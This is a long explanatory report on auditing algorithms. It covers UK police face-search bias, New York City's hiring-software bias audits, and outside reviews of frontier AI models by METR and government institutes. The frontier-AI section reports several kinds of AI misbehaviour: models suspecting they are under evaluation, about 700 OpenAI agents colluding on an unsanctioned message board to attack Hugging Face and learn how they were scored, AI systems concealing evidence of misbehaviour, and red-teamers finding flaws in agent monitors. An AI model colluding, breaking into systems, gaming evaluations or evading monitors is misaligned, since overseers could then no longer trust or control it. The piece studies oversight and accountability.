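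Even rare mistakes matter because police run so many searches. At a rate of 74%, about 216,000 searches in the year returned a possible match. If one in a thousand of those led police to investigate the wrong person, that would be more than 200 people. The inspectorate had recommended wider use of face searches a year earlier, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate their faults.

The ICO audited five forces separately and made 107 recommendations, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The forces accepted all of them at least in part. The audits mainly examined how forces manage personal data, including whether they check their systems for accuracy and bias. Only the audit of Leicestershire Police covered searches of stored images, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police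 use* (2026). A force could follow every recommendation and still use a threshold that produces many more false positives for Black women.

Essex Police responded differently to evidence of bias. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, reported that the force paused its live face-recognition cameras, which scan people in public places, after academics found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. The comparison is not entirely fair to the police chiefs, because a single force can suspend live cameras more easily than a national database that detectives everywhere use, but it shows that a pause was a realistic response.

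### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office chose an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace Cognitec's, and the National Physical Laboratory tested it too. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of that test reported that some settings combine high accuracy with "no significant demographic variation in performance". In November 2026, the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* made a stronger claim, describing a new algorithm for these searches as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias".

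The first claim does not support the second because, as with Amsterdam's pilot, a difference that chance could explain is not evidence of fairness. In the Cognitec test, at a threshold of 0.85, the laboratory considered the variation in false positives too small to be statistically significant, even though the rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white people. By the same standard, one could have called the old software unbiased in its false positives at that setting.

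The new algorithm may well be much better, but how equally it treats people in practice will still depend on the threshold. The Home Office wrote that police can consider changing the settings "as a matter of operational policy", and police changed them in 2024 when the stricter threshold produced too few leads. If the new system also returns fewer candidates, forces will have the same reason to ask for a lower threshold. A commitment to publish the threshold, and to retest before anyone changes it, would protect people better than a favourable test of the algorithm alone.

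The Home Office originally planned to test the new algorithm in operation in early 2026. It now expects forces to be able to adopt it from 2027.

### The planned law

In November 2026, after the consultation, the government promised a single independent watchdog and a law on police face recognition. Under the plan, police could use only technologies that had passed independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. The watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules, though the Home Office expects this to happen only in extreme cases. The laboratory had no such power in 2024, and neither it nor the data regulator had a say in setting the threshold.

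A duty to test would probably not have changed what happened that year, because the police already had a test. The law would also need to specify who sets the maximum error rate, whether that limit applies to each group separately, and how soon a regulator must see the results. Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reports that digital rights groups had asked in June for what they considered the minimum human rights protections in the new law.

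William Webster, the current Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan but thought it lacked detail. His *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists the questions he wanted the government to answer, including who would "determine the efficacy and acceptability of individual technological applications". When he asked this on 17 November, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in Parliament.

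## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to choose among job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no pass mark for the audit. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

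The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates, but only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines this phrase narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Software that screens CVs at an early stage can be covered even if a person makes the final choice. According to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), software that searches a CV bank for people to invite is not covered, because those people have not applied for a job.

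An auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor chooses and hires the auditor, and the city does not approve auditors. The city code, as American Legal Publishing reproduces it, sets a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of unlawful use at the maximum penalties would cost about $547,000.

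### The impact ratio

The main figure in an audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and the software selects 60 of the men and 40 of the women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The auditor must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women. The employer must publish the ratios along with the selection rates, the number of applicants in each group, the source of the data, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.

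The ratio does not reflect sample size. If the software had selected 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio would also be 0.67, but chance alone would often produce such a gap. With 200 of each and the same selection rates, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. The ratio can also hide a large difference in rejections. Software that passes 90% of men and 80% of women has a ratio of 0.89 but rejects women twice as often as men. As with Amsterdam's fraud model, the choice of measure affects how biased the software looks.

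For software that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median. The ratio of the women's share to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, made up of 140 men and 60 women, the ratio of women's to men's interview rates is 0.43. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) criticises the law's measures for not matching the way employers use the tools.

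### No passing mark

Under the *four-fifths rule*, long used in US employment practice, an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls it a rule of thumb. An employer can defend a lower ratio by showing that the method is job-related and necessary for the business.

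Local Law 144 uses the same arithmetic but sets no minimum ratio and does not require an employer to act on a bad result. The city's rule illustrates the calculation with an imaginary tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", where the ratio is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer who published these figures could keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

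One argument against setting a minimum ratio is that it would sometimes penalise small employers for bad luck. The example has only 12 Asian women, and one more high score among them would raise their ratio from 0.33 to 0.44. The law was supposed to work through publicity instead. Applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, so employers would buy fairer ones. This depends on applicants being able to find and understand the audits.

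### What the audits leave out

Local Law 144 does not require an audit to test whether the software picks people who are good at the job. Software that chose applicants at random would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. Without such a test, low ratios are also harder to interpret, because readers cannot judge whether the employer has a good reason for the disparity unless they know whether the scores predict performance.

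The required calculations cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so an auditor doesn't have to check for discrimination by age or disability. Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, note that the EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring, in 2023, concerned age. The tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 over software that automatically rejected older applicants. A city bias audit could have reported good ratios for the same software.

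Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can conceal bias at each of them. Suppose one employer's software selects 50 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, and another's selects 25 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. At each employer, one sex is selected at half the rate of the other, a ratio of 0.5. In the combined data, 75 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women are selected, a ratio of 1. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance does not distinguish between ratios for pooled data and ratios for a single position, although US employment standards already consider single positions.

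The rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the algorithm and what evidence to collect, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. In one of the city's examples, the vendor gives the auditor data on past applicants. An auditor can therefore meet the law's minimum by doing arithmetic on the vendor's figures, without seeing the software.

### Why a missing audit proves little

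In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits, as a determined job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked what the students found and gave employers a chance to correct the findings. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice about their use of a tool, and 11 had posted both. Most of the employers hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to jobs in shops or warehouses.

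The other 95% were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Suppose two companies use identical software to score applicants. One gives the score 60% of the weight and an interview 40%, so it needs an audit. The other weights them equally and needs no audit, provided that it never uses the score to overrule the interviewer. Outsiders cannot see the weights, and the law has no formal procedure for challenging the employer's decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

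A missing audit could also mean that the employer uses no such software, has not heard of the law, is still looking for an auditor, or has posted the audit somewhere the students did not find. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Because of it, a search of employers' websites cannot show how many are breaking the law. If 5 of 100 employers post audits, the number breaking the law is 5 if it covers 10 of the 100 and 55 if it covers 60.

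Some employers have an incentive to hide an unfavourable audit. An applicant could use a low ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The published audits therefore probably make hiring software look fairer than it is. The threat of federal enforcement has weakened since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to give this type of discrimination case low priority, but applicants can still sue.

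### What the published audits contain

Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell study (2.3%) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found that 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are more compatible than they seem, because the reports in the Cornell study had about 30 ratios each. If each ratio had a 2.3% chance of being low, independently of the others, about half of such reports would contain at least one low ratio. An applicant who finds a low ratio should therefore check how many people it covers before drawing a conclusion.

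Missing information about applicants is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some of the people the software had assessed. In one of the city's examples, an imaginary tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.84. The tool also assessed 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black and the tool had rejected them all, the ratio would be 0.51. If it had selected them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

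Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

The city allows audits to use invented "test data" in place of data on real applicants when an employer has too little of it, and 16% of the audit reports did so. In some of these, the candidates' scores came from a random number generator, so the ratios contained no information about how the software treats people.

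Vendors and auditors still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Companies only had to publish the ratios, but when the law took effect, some news outlets reported that they would have to prove their software was free of racial and gender bias.

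### Enforcement

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city department had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers posted the results, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits.

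The city took the 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so the review could not have found an employer that had illegally published nothing. The 17 potential violations came from companies that had made some effort to comply.

The department otherwise relied mainly on complaints. When the state's auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead. The department told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But applicants rarely know how much weight a tool had in their rejection, and even those who suspected a violation had trouble reporting it.

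The department agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including demonstrations of the software and better checks of audits. It declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, citing limited resources. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power.

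Enforcement may become stricter. Samuel Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, took over the department in early 2026, and it now has a larger budget and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. But many of the department's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, so its checks of bias audits may not change much. The department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists no amendment that would set a minimum ratio or stop employers from deciding for themselves whether the law applies to them.

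### HireVue's voluntary audit

Before the city's law took effect, two hiring companies commissioned audits that went beyond calculating impact ratios. One was HireVue, whose software scores recorded video interviews for employers such as Walmart and Goldman Sachs. In 2020 it hired ORCAA, a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, author of *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book on the harms of algorithms.

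ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers HireVue's ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software used video answers and games to score candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the software rejected the lowest-ranked, and people reviewed the rest. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the assessments could fail. It therefore considered some disability issues that the city's audits leave out.

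ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but warned that its audit was not comprehensive. ORCAA had not examined the custom assessments that HireVue built for individual clients, and the use it had examined was "not necessarily common or representative". It found that the software accurately predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, but this does not show that high scorers are good at the job. ORCAA also accepted HireVue's word that it had made the changes it reported.

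In a January press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favourable conclusion and called the audited product "a representative use case", which contradicted ORCAA's warning. ORCAA had encouraged the company to choose a challenging case, so the audit may have been harder to pass than an audit of a typical product. Even so, many people accused HireVue of using the narrow audit as a publicity stunt, according to The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021).

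Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported both the audit and the end of HireVue's analysis of candidates' faces. ORCAA's report says the phase-out had begun before the audit, which suggests that the audit did not prompt it.

The audit led to the discovery that the software was setting aside videos from some ethnic groups more often than others. It left about 5% of all videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech or other content. Very short answers, such as "I don't know", explained much of the difference between groups. HireVue began scoring these answers automatically, which closed the gap. But a person no longer reviewed them, and ORCAA does not report whether the change helped or hurt those candidates' chances.

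### The Pymetrics audit

Researchers at Northeastern University audited the software of Pymetrics, a company that used games to assess job candidates. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes the audit. The researchers examined the company's source code and data, and found that it tested its models against the four-fifths rule, as it claimed. They did not test whether people who did well at the games would do well at the job.

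The paper called the work "an independent audit". But Pymetrics had paid for it through a grant to the university, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive, Frida Polli. In medicine, people have long worried about companies paying for evaluations of their own products. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) later compared this with company-funded research at the conference where the paper appeared.

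The researchers could reasonably reply that they needed the company's cooperation to see its code, and that they disclosed the arrangement so readers could take it into account. The money also matters less for a narrow technical question, such as whether the code runs a particular test, than for a question of judgement. But a company that expects a bad result can decline to take part, so voluntary audits are likely to cover the better products. Local Law 144 was meant to make audits compulsory, but it still lets companies choose and pay their auditors.

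### Records and habits

Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits will not make companies accountable without clear standards and a regulator to enforce them. There is still a good case for narrow audits. Wright and colleagues, despite their criticisms, think the law is most likely to help by making employers measure their results, discuss what their software does and decide whether they need it. One employer told them it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York because of the law.

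The published records have also been useful to outsiders. The state's auditors used them to find 17 potential violations, and Gerchick and colleagues used them to show how much the missing data matters. The records would be more useful if employers had to send every audit to a public archive, because some have replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

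It is harder to say whether applicants are better off when an employer stops using the software. The recruiters who replace it may be more or less biased, and the law does not require employers to publish impact ratios for their decisions.

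## Outside reviews of frontier AI models and the White House Accord

An auditor can satisfy New York City's hiring law by doing arithmetic on the vendor's own figures. Some developers of frontier models have given outsiders much more access, including to unreleased models, internal documents and the staff who train the models. Most of this access is voluntary, though, and each developer negotiates the terms.

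METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has published many such reviews. METR's list of its 2026 work includes tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before the companies released them. It also reviewed several of Anthropic's *risk reports*, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigated what they had done.

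A test before release shows how a model behaves in situations the testers chose. A review of a risk report examines whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion, and that evidence may include staff surveys and forecasts as well as tests. An inquiry after an incident can explain the harm, but it covers one event and may reveal little about how often similar ones occur.

Evaluators can also test a company's safeguards by attacking them. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and found several new vulnerabilities. Findings like these are easy to trust because the company's engineers can repeat the attacks. If the employee had found nothing, readers would have learned only that one person had failed to find a vulnerability in three weeks.

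### Access, time and publication

METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for about four weeks before its release in August 2025. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report, so readers could not tell whether the company had asked for changes.

Anthropic has since offered better terms. In October 2026 it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team's six members work on company hardware and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. In the reviews METR published the following month, however, Anthropic could still remove the evidence behind a conclusion.

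The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release under voluntary agreements. It is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe and takes no part in decisions to release them. In May 2024 it published results for five models identified only by colour names, so outsiders could not tell which company's model had done badly. It now often names the models, as in its report on GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks.

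The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department. In 2024, under an earlier name, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. That year it tested OpenAI's o1 with the UK institute, and both noted that their time was limited. In 2025 it found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

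Government testers can use secret information, such as details about weapons, that a nonprofit could not. The executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* provides for classified benchmarks. The government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models was also still confidential in September 2026. Secrecy is sensible for a test that could teach someone to build a weapon, but a clean result gives people little reason for confidence if they don't know what the government tested or how.

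Companies also have a good reason to limit what outsiders can see, because every extra organisation with access is another target for thieves. In 2026, METR reported two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key for using public models in one and probed METR's public systems in the other. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information.

Even generous access may come too late. In January 2025, 18 months before the Hugging Face break-in, METR argued that testing before release is not enough, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

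### When a model suspects a test

Unlike a face-matching algorithm, which performs the same way whether or not someone is testing it, a frontier model may detect that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's most capable models, considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

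A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it may not behave any differently. But suspicion makes a clean result much harder to interpret. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 tests and the model never misbehaves. If all the tests are informative, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of them and behaved well for that reason, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and the upper bound for those conditions is about 7%.

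The evaluators cannot tell from the results which bound applies, because a model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it suspects a test would both pass all 1,000 tests. They could compare the model's behaviour with and without signs of suspicion, but 40 cases are too few to reveal a rare problem. They also can't be sure they have found every case of suspicion, since they see only what the model writes in its reasoning.

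The problem would be smaller if models were just as likely to suspect a test in ordinary use, because they would then have the same reason to behave well there. Evaluators can also make their tests more realistic or study records of real use. Both help, although a more capable model may detect subtler signs that a situation is artificial.

Companies report their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders can hardly tell whether training simply taught the models to game those benchmarks. An evaluator would need to know what the company trained the model on, which testing the finished model cannot reveal.

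### Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to review a pilot report on *sabotage risk*, the danger that a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read both redacted and unredacted drafts, so it knew what Anthropic was withholding from the public. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review. METR (2026) again had an unredacted copy when it reviewed the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

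METR was more critical two months later, when it reviewed another argument about the same model. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

Part of that evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do research by itself in key fields.

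Anthropic could therefore have truthfully announced that METR agreed the risk was very low. Anyone who read only that announcement would not have known that METR had rejected the company's argument. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report and published a second review to cover the expected changes.

In its original review, METR also identified a gap that became important later in the year. Anthropic had concentrated on AI that could do all of a researcher's work, and METR objected that AI might greatly speed up research well before it could do that. METR recommended better surveys and measures that would show a change earlier.

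In August Anthropic published its next risk report. The public version acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR had read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate the acceleration from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and got 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been a more informative description.

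The public wording was literally consistent with an estimate of 1.97. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, and a reader would probably take "not yet" to mean the company was well below the figure. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

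### The assessment of November 2026

METR published that review on 5 November, alongside a much larger study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR conducted the larger study. A small METR team, equivalent to about 2.5 full-time employees, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

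*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". It included benchmark scores for internal models, measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

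METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were near 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence was an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

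The estimate depends on choices that reasonable analysts could make differently. Other ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so the 1.4 figure could be misleading instead. The best models also already get nearly everything right on many of the benchmarks, so further improvement is hard to see.

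METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with considerable uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had exactly doubled, that estimate would mean that without AI's help, Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

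Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. If so, the result is less likely to reflect the researchers' expectations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out some of METR's qualifications when it summarised the analysis as showing that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had made that estimate only for well-specified tasks, and was unsure how closely those tasks tracked broader usefulness.

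### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of progress in algorithms and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

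This is a respectable reason, since helping competitors catch up could make the race to build more powerful models faster and more dangerous. But keeping the same information secret would also serve Anthropic's commercial interest, and an outsider can't tell which motive led to a particular cut.

According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it. This ambiguity makes the redactions matter more. Other experts could usually look for mistakes or propose a different reading, but here they can only decide how far to trust METR.

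METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models for the work. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to mid-August 2026, so it does not depend on Anthropic for money. However, it can continue only with Anthropic's permission, and it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict check the person's work.

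Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making its models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so Anthropic did not suppress a finding. But a company that can withdraw a question during a review could do so because the early evidence looks bad. Because METR disclosed the change, readers at least know that the question remains open.

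Microsoft's second review was more credible because its result went against the company that had paid for it. It is harder to tell whether METR's main finding went against Anthropic's interests. Faster progress alarms people who worry about AI, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might welcome faster progress. METR's criticism of the August risk report is a better sign of its independence, because it is hard to see how that criticism would have helped Anthropic.

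On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on its observations of current ones. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the team, had concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The timing suggests METR may have influenced the company, but Anthropic might have reached the same decision from its own forecasts.

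### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

Nobody disputed that something had gone wrong when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In August 2026 METR published a brief investigation of how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the evaluation, rather than stealing the answers.

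Investigators can establish the first two findings from records of what the agents did. The motive is less certain, because investigators have to infer it partly from what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect what caused its behaviour. The motive still matters for prevention, because hiding the answers more carefully would not be enough to stop agents that were trying to find out about the scoring.

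The agents were communicating, so one agent's decision could influence hundreds of others. As with the repeated mannequin drops at the pool, the evaluation was closer to one trial than to 1,200, so the counts do not show that an agent of this kind has a 58% chance of joining an attack. To estimate a rate, outsiders would need records from many other evaluations, including uneventful ones.

An inquiry also depends on the company's records. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as critical to security. There was no established procedure for such inquiries, though on 28 July METR had published a proposal for which questions outside investigators should answer and what access they might need. METR needed OpenAI's cooperation because, unlike investigators of an American plane crash, it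 could not compel witnesses or companies to provide evidence.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training began in July, so METR's findings cannot have caused it. A later exercise had a clearer effect. Employees of METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, as it existed up to 21 July. They found several new vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

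### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of such incidents, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as a one-page pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing". *President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal) lists the layers as technical controls on the models, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

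Outside audits and board oversight could work well together. An auditor might find a fault that the internal team missed or preferred not to report, and an independent board committee could make the managers fix it. OpenAI released its faulty update to GPT-4o in April 2025 partly because it gave too little weight to its testers' unease, and a committee outside the launch process might have asked about that. This arrangement would work only if the committee received the auditor's findings in full and was willing to delay a product.

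The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced deadlines that the companies had accepted (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

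A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to check. It will also write those standards itself. Amsterdam's bias condition was difficult to meet, but these companies could set standards they already satisfy. An auditor who only checked compliance would then report success. The auditor would be more useful if it also judged whether the standards were strict enough.

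Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not define an auditor's qualifications or independence, or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise even if one commissioned a thorough review and the other a superficial one. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells AI assurance and could gain business from stricter rules on who may provide it, but her argument does not depend on that interest, and New York's hiring audits show the same problem.

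Another professional auditor called for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market also protects careful auditors from cheaper, less careful competitors. Auditors have an obvious interest in this argument too. But a company that wants a thorough audit does face a real difficulty, since its competitors may pay less for an easier one and make the same announcement.

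Anthropic connected its work with METR to the Accord and published its own criteria for evaluators, which say they should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test, but it may not be operationally independent, because it works on Anthropic's hardware and needs its data. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consulting firm that partners with it to help businesses adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms.

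### Choosing and paying auditors

Under the Accord, as in New York, the company can choose and pay its auditor. Suppose it can privately approach three firms, each with an independent 50% chance of objecting to its controls. The chance that at least one will not object is 87.5%. The company can hire that firm, and the public will see only a favourable report, even if the auditor is honest.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes several remedies. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable opinion. People moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period. Such a rule might have prevented the job offer to METR's team member. The paper also recommends urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.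 Experiments in other industries suggest that changing how auditors are paid can change what they report.

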